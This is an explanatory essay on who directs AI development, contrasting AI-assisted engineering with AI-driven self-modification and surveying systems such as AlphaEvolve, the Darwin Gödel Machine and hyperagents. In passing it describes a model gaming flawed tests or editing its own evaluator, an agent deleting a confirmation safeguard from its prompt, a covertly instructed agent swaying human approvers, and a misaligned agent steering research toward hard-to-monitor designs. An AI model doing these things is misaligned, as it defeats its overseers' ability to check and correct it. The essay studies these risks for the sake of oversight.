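# AI-assisted engineering and AI-driven self-modification: who directs the development of AI models

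## How a frontier model is made, and where the idea of self-modification comes from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. Making one takes a large company months of work and a great deal of computing power, or "compute". Older models now do a good part of that work by writing code, running experiments and tracking down faults. As long as people set the goals and accept or reject the results, this is AI-assisted engineering. In AI-driven self-modification, the system decides on lasting changes to itself or its successor. The two can look alike from outside because an AI system may write the code in both cases. The difference is who decides, so it helps to know which stages of making a model involve decisions.

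### From an aim to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release. Developers choose the model's aim and architecture before the first stage. In practice, the stages don't run strictly in order, because developers test the model, go back and train it again.

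Making a new model starts with deciding what it should be better at and how much compute to spend on it. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, officials and academics, research scientists make these choices. They form hypotheses, rank ideas and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing and make it run faster. The two jobs overlap. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company can't afford to choose the wrong goals very often.

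Before developers can train a model toward an aim, they have to turn the aim into an objective, which consists of something the system should achieve and a score for how well it did. Whoever chooses the score has considerable influence over what the model becomes. For example, a company that wants a model to write good software has no direct measure of "good", so it may count how many automatic tests the model's programs pass. That score doesn't match the aim exactly, and a model can raise it by exploiting a flaw in the tests.

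The architecture is the design of the neural network: how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one computes. Numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. Designers choose the architecture in advance, and training then sets the weights automatically, adjusting them when the network makes mistakes. Nearly all of today's leading models share one architecture, the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to determine which parts of the input matter most, such as which words carry the meaning of a sentence. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on the company's own use of AI, gives the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model (a network in which only some parts work on any given input) as examples of major new ideas that arrive years apart.

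Next, developers gather and clean the training data, a huge number of examples from across the internet. They delete duplicates. They also filter out harmful material and sometimes dangerous knowledge, which lets them decide what the model won't learn.

In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples. A language model usually learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and the training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This goes on for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant. Someone has to decide when to start such an expensive run, and whether to stop it or change its settings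 if the score stops improving.

Post-training prepares the base model for use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good outcome. The reward can come from people who say which of several answers they prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Often another language model does the judging. Toner and colleagues report that developers now use language models at massive scale to filter data and grade solutions. One company employee told their workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. AI therefore already helps produce the material that shapes the next model, though in this case a person had asked for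 it.

Training alternates with evaluation until the model meets the developers' specifications. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, the model gets a real codebase and bug report and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own checks. People have to choose which tests count and what result is good enough, but results before deployment don't reliably predict how a system will do in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

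A trained model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that lets it plan, remember and use tools such as a web browser. Together they make an agent, a system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An AI "changing itself" could mean a change to its scaffold, its weights or its architecture, which are very different undertakings. A programmer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon without changing any weights. Changing the weights normally takes more training, and a new architecture usually means training a new network.

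Companies often use a finished model internally before deciding whether to release it, a stage called internal deployment. Researchers commonly start using a new model before the public can, so it may be helping to build its successor before any outsider has tried it, which makes the development process a loop. Outsiders know especially little about systems at this stage. If the company releases the model, it can offer access through a website or a programming interface and keep the weights private, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, in which case it can never recall them. After release, the company collects feedback and updates the system, and the next round of development begins.

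### Where the idea of a self-improving machine comes from

The idea that machines might run this loop by themselves predates the transformer by decades. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

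Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument starts with a machine that already beats people at everything, so it gives little guidance about systems that are better than people at some parts of the design work and worse at others, which are what AI companies have had to deal with so far. It also doesn't address who chooses what the next machine should be good at.

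In *Re: AI*, a post to a mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) explained "seed AI", a term he had invented. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. *Seed AI*, an entry in LessWrong's online wiki, says that the program rewrites itself without human intervention and probably starts with minimal intelligence. This is a large change from Good's version, because self-improvement can begin far below the human level.

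Yudkowsky's picture fits a program that someone wrote line by line, but it is harder to apply to a neural network. Most of what a network can do depends on its weights, which no one wrote. Researchers still understand the inner workings of large models poorly, and a model would not come to understand itself just by reading all the source code used to train it.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a mathematical form. The machine that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes takes its name from Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formulas can refer to themselves. It starts with a program, *p*, that has two parts. One part acts in the world, perhaps quite badly. The other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, which describe the hardware, *p* itself, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*. A typical choice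 of *u* is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step, *T* is the machine's last step, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its surroundings.

The proof searcher produces pairs, each containing a program that would rewrite *p* and an attempted proof that making this rewrite now would give a higher *u* than leaving *p* as it is. When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

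Leaving *p* as it is includes continuing the search, along with every better rewrite the search might still find. A proof that switching now is better must therefore show that waiting isn't worth it, which keeps the machine from taking the first small improvement and missing a bigger one. This let Schmidhuber show that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the utility function, the axioms and the machine's resources.

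The proof requirement is a serious limitation because the machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can express true statements that it cannot prove. Limited time and memory reduce the number of improvements the machine can use even further. Developers of large neural networks face a more basic problem because they have no general way to prove beforehand that a change will make a network better at, say, writing software. Instead, they make the change, train the network and run tests.

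Schmidhuber wanted to remove "the restrictive need for human effort", and his design requires a proof for each rewrite instead of a person's approval. A later summary, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The machine is free to rewrite every line of its own code, but it starts out judging each rewrite against a goal that somebody else gave it.

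### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Leading AI companies now say that AI is speeding up AI development, and they publish figures on it. At some of them, models write most of the code. Anthropic points to the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. For its best model, this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to twelve hours a year after that. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, which means that agents accounted for most of the working time by the company's own count. That number measures effort, so an agent's day on a failed experiment counts as much as a day on a breakthrough.

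The headlines go further. TIME's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) covered the companies' push to automate AI research, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing "early signs" of AI "building itself". Anthropic gave its own essay a similar title, but wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." It defined the term as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously.

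Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, gave a September figure of 26% for the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. By "leads", the company means that Claude can complete most of a given task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, under human supervision, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*. Many readers will take the word to mean that Claude decides what to work on, but under the company's definition somebody else may well have chosen the task.

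The term "recursive self-improvement" is also used inconsistently. The Associated Press found that some companies apply it to any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A fully autonomous process would be new, and some people close to the work think it is near. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. The workshop participants in Toner and colleagues' report disagreed about whether automation would speed up progress dramatically or level off. Some observers see today's practice as the start of Good's loop, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern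 programming languages, which also saved programmers a great deal of labour without taking decisions away from them.

Three questions bear on that disagreement more directly than counts of lines of code or agent-workdays. Those counts won't settle it, because a system can do nearly all the work while making almost none of the decisions. The first question is who sets the goals, which includes choosing the problems and the scores as well as the overall aim. The second is who approves changes to a model's code, training and architecture. The third is who decides when a model goes into use inside the company and when it is released to the public. Different parties can make these decisions. In Schmidhuber's machine, a person supplies the goal but no person approves the changes. A company could also let agents alter its training code unsupervised while its executives controlled every release.

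## Assistance and self-modification defined and told apart

Suppose an AI agent writes a patch for the code that will train its company's next model. An engineer reads the patch, tests it on a small network, likes the result and adds it to the codebase. This is AI-assisted engineering, because people set the goal and a person approved the patch. Now suppose the agent adds the same patch itself because it passed an automatic test, and nobody reviews it. This is AI-driven self-modification, in which an AI system decides on and makes lasting changes to itself or its successor without a person deciding on each one.

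An AI system "decides" on a change when its output settles the matter and no person chooses between that output and the alternatives. This doesn't imply that the system has a will. The change also has to last. A model that rereads its draft answer and corrects a mistake hasn't modified itself, since the next conversation starts with exactly the same model. Successors count because companies seldom alter a model while it runs; they train a new one and switch to it. The words "each change" are needed because people can build a self-modifying system, choose its goal and remain able to shut it down without deciding on any of the changes it makes.

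The contrast between assistance and self-modification still combines several questions: what changes, who proposes the change, who judges it, whose objective it serves, and whether the gain makes the next improvement easier. A system can look like an assistant on one of these questions and like Yudkowsky's seed AI on another.

### What changes, and for how long

A system can change its own answer or the process that trains its successor, as well as its scaffold, weights or architecture. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found researchers using words such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" for very different things. One difference is how long the change lasts. An improved answer lasts only until the task ends. Test-time training, which adjusts the weights while the model is in use, produces changes that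 last for a session. Edits to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

Chen and colleagues sort the papers by what the system improves: its behaviour in use (393 papers), its weights in a training phase (340), the evaluator (318) or AI research itself (139). The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. The evaluator is the test, metric or judge that determines whether a proposed change stays. It has its own category because they define a self-improving system as one that takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, and "better" has no meaning without an evaluator. An agent that edits its own scaffold can still fail a fixed test, but if it can also edit the test, it can pass by making the test easier.

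*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes two ways besides writing code that today's AI can lead to better AI. AI systems can produce data, such as proofs, tools and worked solutions, that later models learn from or look up. Groups of agents can also specialise and put the resources this saves into more agents and further specialisation. The data route shows why a definition of self-modification has to mention decisions. A model helps to shape its successor when its worked solutions end up in the successor's training set, but if an engineer picked those solutions, the engineer made the decision and the model did not.

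### Who judges the change

Loop closure is the degree to which proposing, testing, accepting and installing improvements runs without human decisions. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite determines which changes are kept, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Combining these three degrees with the four kinds of improvement gives a grid of twelve cells, and nearly all the papers belong in the "on the loop" row. But companies publish only part of what they do, so the survey may well omit the most advanced loops.

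Development with a human in the loop counts as assistance, and closed-loop development counts as self-modification if the system is working on itself or its successor. The many cases in between are harder to classify. People are still deciding if they audit a change before it takes effect, but if they only check a sample afterwards, most changes have gone in without anyone deciding on them. An agent that edits its own scaffold with only this later sampling is already modifying itself, even though a diagram of the process would show a person overseeing it.

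Chen and colleagues instead draw the central distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, so no external standard stays fixed. They add that their grid takes the objective as given, so it records who checks an improvement against the current criterion but not whether that criterion is still the right one.

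A system can run a closed loop entirely within a question that someone else has set. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. A system at level 3 selects experiments, runs them, analyses the results and updates its model, but only within a predefined question. At level 4 it can form subsidiary questions in a broad area that people have marked out. It identifies important problems for itself only at level 5.

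Operational closure sounds like loop closure but measures something else. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses the term for the fraction of a potential gain that survives the whole development pipeline and comes back as more productive research. This fraction, χ, appears in a condition for improvements to feed on themselves:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing limited the effect, and *σ* is how fast further progress gets harder. A small gain grows over later development cycles when *R* is above 1 and fades when *R* is below 1.

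With illustrative values of *a* = 3 and *σ* = 2, a laboratory whose staff review AI-written work quickly and well might pass on 80% of the potential gain, giving *R* = 0.8 × 3 / 2 = 1.2. A laboratory that has removed people from the loop, but whose agents produce work that mostly fails its tests, might pass on 30%, giving *R* = 0.45. Improvement feeds on itself only in the laboratory with human reviewers. Burtsev accordingly treats operational closure as a property of the development process, not of the model's autonomy. Human review can still become the constraint, because reviewers may fall behind as agents produce more, which lowers χ.

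Recursive improvement can happen without a single AI rewriting itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also read Good's argument as a claim about feedback in technological development that can involve agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers together. They separate three claims: that AI can help with AI research, that the resulting better AI can help more, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish either of the stronger ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, has improved algorithms used in building AI, but it still relied on objectives and evaluators that people supplied.

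These differences explain why writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Willison (2026) describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors", which requires only assistance, whereas Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy.

### Choosing a goal and changing oneself

A machine can modify itself while still following its instructions, or stop following them without modifying itself, though people tend to imagine that a self-modifying machine has also stopped following its instructions.

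| | People set the goal | The system sets its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The system does not change itself** | Claude speeds up the training code of a small model in Anthropic's standard test | An AI scientist picks its own problems in chemistry, with its weights and scaffold fixed (hypothetical) |
| **The system changes itself** | The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own code to do better on tests its designers chose | A system rewrites both itself and the standard by which it judges the rewrites (hypothetical) |

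In the test at the top left, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't carry over to real training runs. The later model far outperforms a person at this exercise, but Anthropic sets its goal, just as it did for the earlier model.

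The line between the columns blurs because large goals contain smaller ones. In another Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, so they chose many small goals. The project still belongs in the left-hand column because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

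He, Liang and colleagues (2026) put the boundary in the same place in *ZGCM-1*, a report on a small open model. On their five-level scale, a system at level 4 plans, acts and tries again within objectives that people define, while a system at level 5 also identifies the research objectives. Nine of the main contributors rated how far AI had taken over eleven kinds of task in their own project, and one of the 99 ratings was a 5. These are impressions, not measurements, but the contributors had handed agents a good deal of their work and evidently didn't think they had handed over the choice of objectives.

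The two properties can be treated as independent even when a system can rewrite anything about itself, including its goal, because being able to rewrite a goal isn't the same as choosing one. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, could drop its utility function, but would do so only if dropping it scored higher under that function than keeping it.

The objection is stronger for neural networks. No line of code in a network specifies its goal, and as Sienicki and Sienicki note, what a system learns to do need not maximise the criterion it was trained on. A network that retrains itself to write better software might end up pursuing a slightly different goal that neither a person nor the network chose. The two properties are conceptually independent, but in practice a system that keeps changing its weights runs some risk of changing its goal, while a system that only edits a list of tools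 mostly does not.

### A scale for each decision

Several published scales rate how much of AI development AI now does. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ lists more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Anthropic has graded its own work on such a scale. By its estimate, AI at least does large chunks of the task under close human direction in more than 90% of that work, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Like counts of code, these scores leave open who directs the work. That depends on decision rights, meaning the authority to settle particular questions. Each of them can sit at one of four steps:

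1. A person decides.
2. AI proposes and a person decides.
3. AI decides and a person can veto.
4. AI decides alone.

Steps 2 and 3 can involve the same people reading the same messages, but if nobody answers, the change waits at step 2 and goes ahead at step 3. A veto's usefulness also depends on how much time people have to use it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run went on for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. People did have a veto, but anything irreversible the agent could do before then was effectively at step 4.

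A company can hold several positions on this scale at once. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They divide decisions into setting directions and authorising steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. They warn that an average across a company's work can mislead, because people may have some part in most of it while AI leads every task in one line of research.

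### One attention design in four versions

A single change makes the scale easier to follow. In a standard transformer, attention compares each fragment of text with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of time and memory when the text is long. Sliding-window attention compares each fragment only with a recent stretch. The model in *ZGCM-1* uses a form of windowed attention in five layers for every layer that covers the whole text. At a length of 256,000 fragments, this made the model almost four times as fast and cut the memory it needs for earlier text by a factor of 6.4. A large company might adopt a similar design.

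In the simplest form of assistance, people make all the decisions. A research lead hears that customers want the model to read long contracts, sets the goal of making long texts cheaper to process, and chooses the score used to measure progress. A researcher thinks of the five-to-one layout. AI agents write the code, run forty small experiments overnight and plot the results, which may be most of the labour. The researcher then chooses the layout, the head of training commits the compute, and executives decide whether to use the model internally and, later, whether to release it.

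When each decision moves to step 2, the ideas start to come from the agents. One agent reads the usage logs and suggests fixing memory for long texts. It proposes a score, sketches six layouts and recommends the five-to-one version. Weeks later it drafts the case for a full training run, and then for release. Each time, the work stops until somebody approves. This is still assistance, even if the staff had no ideas of their own.

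At step 3 the agent proceeds without stopping unless someone objects. It announces that it will adopt the layout, start training on Friday and move the company's other agents to the new model a week after the run ends. If the head of training reads the announcement, thinks about it and lets it stand, a person has arguably made the decision. If the announcement goes unread among four hundred others, no person has decided, and the agent has changed its successor on its own authority.

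If every decision is at step 4, the agent chooses long texts as the problem, sets the score, adopts the layout, trains the model, switches the company's agents over and publishes, and people find out from the logs. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that leading companies have not reached this point, because people still set the higher-level directions and make the most consequential go/no-go decisions.

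All four versions could produce the same weights, so an outsider who examined only the finished model couldn't tell which had happened. But the versions can lead to different results when the score misses a problem. Suppose the windowed layers make the model worse at following an instruction that appeared two hundred pages earlier, and no test covers this. A researcher who has to approve the layout may think to ask about it, while an agent that decides alone will catch it only if its own checks happen to include it. Pistillo and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which a misaligned agent (one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) steers research towards the architectures that people would find hardest to monitor.

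Real projects mix levels of AI autonomy. *ZGCM-1* places the design of architectures and learning algorithms at level 2 of its own scale, where people specify the procedure and AI carries it out. It places experimentation at level 4. Agents had a fair amount of freedom in testing designs but much less in deciding what the designs should be.

### Hard examples

If a manager signs every change that AI agents propose without reading any of them, the arrangement is formally step 2, because no change goes ahead without the signature. But the manager would sign a terrible proposal as readily as a good one, so the approval doesn't affect which changes are made. If the agents are changing their own scaffold or their successor, this is in practice self-modification. It differs from a true step 4 only in that the manager could start reading the proposals at any time.

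Reading may not be enough either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly instructed to favour, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway. The report suggests testing approvers by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they override, which would distinguish our manager from a careful one within a week.

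Another case is an agent that can edit only its own prompt. After each task it adds a line about what it learned, and its weights never change. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things*, an essay on LessWrong, describes better scaffolding around an unchanged model as improvement "of systems, not of minds". That seems right, because the agent has changed itself but not the model inside it. This counts as self-modification unless the prompt resets every morning, so the change doesn't last, or a user approves each line, in which case the agent is assisting. Even a small edit qualifies, because one line telling the agent to skip a confirmation step could remove a safeguard. The essay warns that improvement at this level can cause massive harm.

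If a model trains its successor towards a goal written by people, and no person decides on the changes along the way, this is self-modification and belongs at the bottom left of the table. It is recursive only if the successor is better at training models, not just at other tasks such as writing legal summaries. Even when people write the goal, they may not fully control the objective. They might write "be honest and useful" and leave the model to turn that into training examples and rewards. This splits the decision right over the objective, because people set the aim at step 1 but the model sets the score at step 4, and training optimises the score.

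In the reverse case, a model picks its own goal but cannot change anything itself. Suppose someone tells a chatbot with no tools or memory to pursue whatever it thinks worthwhile, and it chooses to work on a cure for malaria. Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking autonomy separately from the resources and permissions an agent can use, such as computing power for experiments. This chatbot would score high on autonomy and zero on resources. It could still have an effect through people who act on what it writes. If a laboratory took its research agenda from the chatbot every week, the laboratory would be at step 2 for setting directions and, as before, people might approve proposals without reading them.

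### Whose self?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that it is clear what "itself" refers to, which all of this assumes. Improvement needs some signal of what is better, and something has to produce and revise that signal. Where one draws the boundary around a system affects what the system appears able to do. Salvaggio also notes that today's agents are many instances of the same trained model. If they feed on each other's output with no new source of variety, they may converge on the same ideas.

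The "self" in self-improvement is even harder to define in an actual company, where one model writes code, another grades answers, a third monitors for problems, and several hundred people choose projects and buy chips. If the self is a single model, hardly any current practice is self-improvement, because a model's weights don't change while it helps train the next one. But treating the whole company as the self would make the term apply to every firm that has used its own tools to make better ones, so it would no longer describe anything new about AI.

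One reply is to define "self" more narrowly. Genewein and colleagues say the word is purely structural and means only that the improvement process refers back to itself, so "auto-improvement" would work equally well. This definition removes any suggestion that the machine has an inner self, but it doesn't specify where the process begins and ends, which was the more serious part of the complaint.

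Burtsev draws a boundary around the whole system of AI research and development, including the people in it. This choice makes the mathematics possible. It also means that laboratories can sustain improvement together when neither could alone. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 of a gain at the other. Either laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, so its improvement would die out, but the pair reaches 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The "self" in self-improvement is then an industry. This may be the right boundary for forecasting the speed of progress, but it doesn't show who inside it makes the decisions.

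For that purpose it is better to define the process broadly and specify the degree and location of human involvement, as Sienicki and Sienicki require of anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement. The "self" in self-modification then needs to cover only the system that makes the change, copies of it and the model that will replace it. Some cases are still borderline. For example, if an agent rewrites the scaffold of a rival company's model that happens to work beside it, one could argue about whether the two form a single system. The answer matters little, because it doesn't affect whether a person could have refused the change.

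Salvaggio's objection matters more in law, where someone has to write the definition down. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework for AI, noted that recursive self-improvement has no agreed method of evaluation. Legislators can partly avoid this problem by regulating decisions instead of defining self-improvement. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines 22 terms but not self-improvement. It would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to deploy a model and, separately, whether to use it internally. A company could comply without settling what the "self" is, though it would have to know who makes those two decisions.

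## What self-modifying systems change and what their designers keep fixed

Several research systems already edit their own code, retrain their own weights or design new neural networks. Their makers have published the algorithms, so outsiders can check which parts the AI could change and which it could not. It is harder to find out who decides what inside an AI company.

### Neural architecture search

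The oldest approach predates large language models. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network, called the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. Their software built and trained each network, measured its accuracy on examples not used in training, and used that accuracy as a reward for the controller. The controller gradually learned to propose better designs.

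In this method, neural architecture search, people define the options beforehand, such as how many filters a layer can have and how large they can be, and the search looks for a good combination. It can't come up with a kind of layer that people haven't included. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes it as an algorithm for selecting among human-defined options.

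### AlphaEvolve

Language models removed the need for a menu, because they can write any program. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that uses this ability to improve programs by a kind of artificial evolution. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and code for an evaluator. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt and asks Gemini models for changed versions. The evaluator scores these, and the system stores the good ones in a database that it draws on for the next prompt.

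*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, which it compares to fitness in natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database keeps programs that differ in length or complexity as well as the top scorers, which prevents it from filling up with minor variants of one solution.

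Google uses AlphaEvolve's results in its own business. One program helps assign jobs to machines in the company's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Another found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which sped up one of Gemini's kernels (small, heavily used routines) by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary parts of a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip, and the proposal had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly. In a May 2026 update, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that such algorithms were in use across critical parts of its infrastructure.

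AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so using it to speed up Gemini's training is a small case of AI improving the process that makes its successor. If speeding up the kernel by 23% saved only 1% of the training time, the kernel took up roughly 5% of that time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could save. Gains beyond that have to come from other routines, and somebody has to write an evaluator for each.

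Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve can be quick or very slow. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of the problems and beat it on 20%. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Users may not know exactly what to ask for until they have seen some programs that satisfy their first request.

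### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it and leaves its own code alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took over Schmidhuber's idea of a self-rewriting program but replaced the proof with a test. The procedure is:

1. Start an archive with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
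2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. Have a language model read the parent's logs from a benchmark task and propose one improvement.
4. Let the parent make this improvement to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

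After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed, so the gains came from the scaffold. The agents had built tools for viewing and editing part of a file, while the original could only handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to pick the best one. A good engineer could have thought of either change. The changes also helped a model they hadn't evolved with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks with the evolved scaffold and 19% with the original.

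Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. The ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored below their own parents, and a version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse. Progress also slowed sooner when the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests the later agents were better at modifying code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this engineering may matter less with newer models, which do well on current benchmarks with simpler scaffolds.

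People influenced the direction of the changes more than the phrase "self-improving" suggests. In step 3, the language model works from a long prompt that people wrote and the agent can't edit. The prompt requires one improvement to general coding ability and rules out fixes for a single task. It also includes the benchmark's private tests, which the agent can't see while attempting the task.

### A successor that rewrites its method of improvement

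In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this fixed prompt, which they saw as a bottleneck. They combined the code that solves tasks and the code that makes changes into one program, a "hyperagent", which can rewrite all of itself. Its starting instruction for making changes is little more than "Modify any part of the codebase". They kept the archive and the rounds of testing.

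On Polyglot the new system did about as well as the old one, its score rising from 8.4% to 26.7%, although nobody had tailored it to coding. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted AI papers, with accuracy rising from zero to 71%. The zero is misleading, because the first agent answered in the wrong format and a coin toss would get about half right. A fairer comparison is the 63% reached by a reviewing program that other researchers had designed by hand.

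The hyperagents also changed how they improved themselves. Nobody told them to keep records, but they wrote code to track scores across generations and created a memory file for their conclusions. In one run, the agent noted that generation 55 was too harsh on papers and that generation 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of them. It then set itself a target of rejecting 55 to 65%.

To test whether such habits help elsewhere, the team took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for olympiad mathematics. The code that makes changes stayed the same throughout. The best graders typically reached 63%, while the original hyperagent typically made no progress in as many rounds. Transferring only the code that makes changes worked almost as well, at 62%. Again, some of the gain came from getting the format right, but the result is good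 evidence that the system had become better at improving agents in general.

These experiments don't show an accelerating process. Given 200 rounds to modify themselves, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be chance. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the reason.

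In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change the rule for choosing parents. It gives each agent a weight *w*, and an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight:

*w* = 1 / (1 + *n*) × 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − *m*)))

Here *α* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working offspring the agent already has. Suppose *m* is 0.4. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four offspring gets a weight of about 0.15. One that scores 0.3 and has none gets about 0.27, so it is nearly twice as likely to be the next parent despite its lower score.

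In a side experiment, the system started with a rule that selected at random, which it could rewrite. In every run, it soon wrote versions of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that adds a bonus for options that have been tried only a few times. Its final average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the rule that people had designed. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the system showed no sign of improving on its designers' rule.

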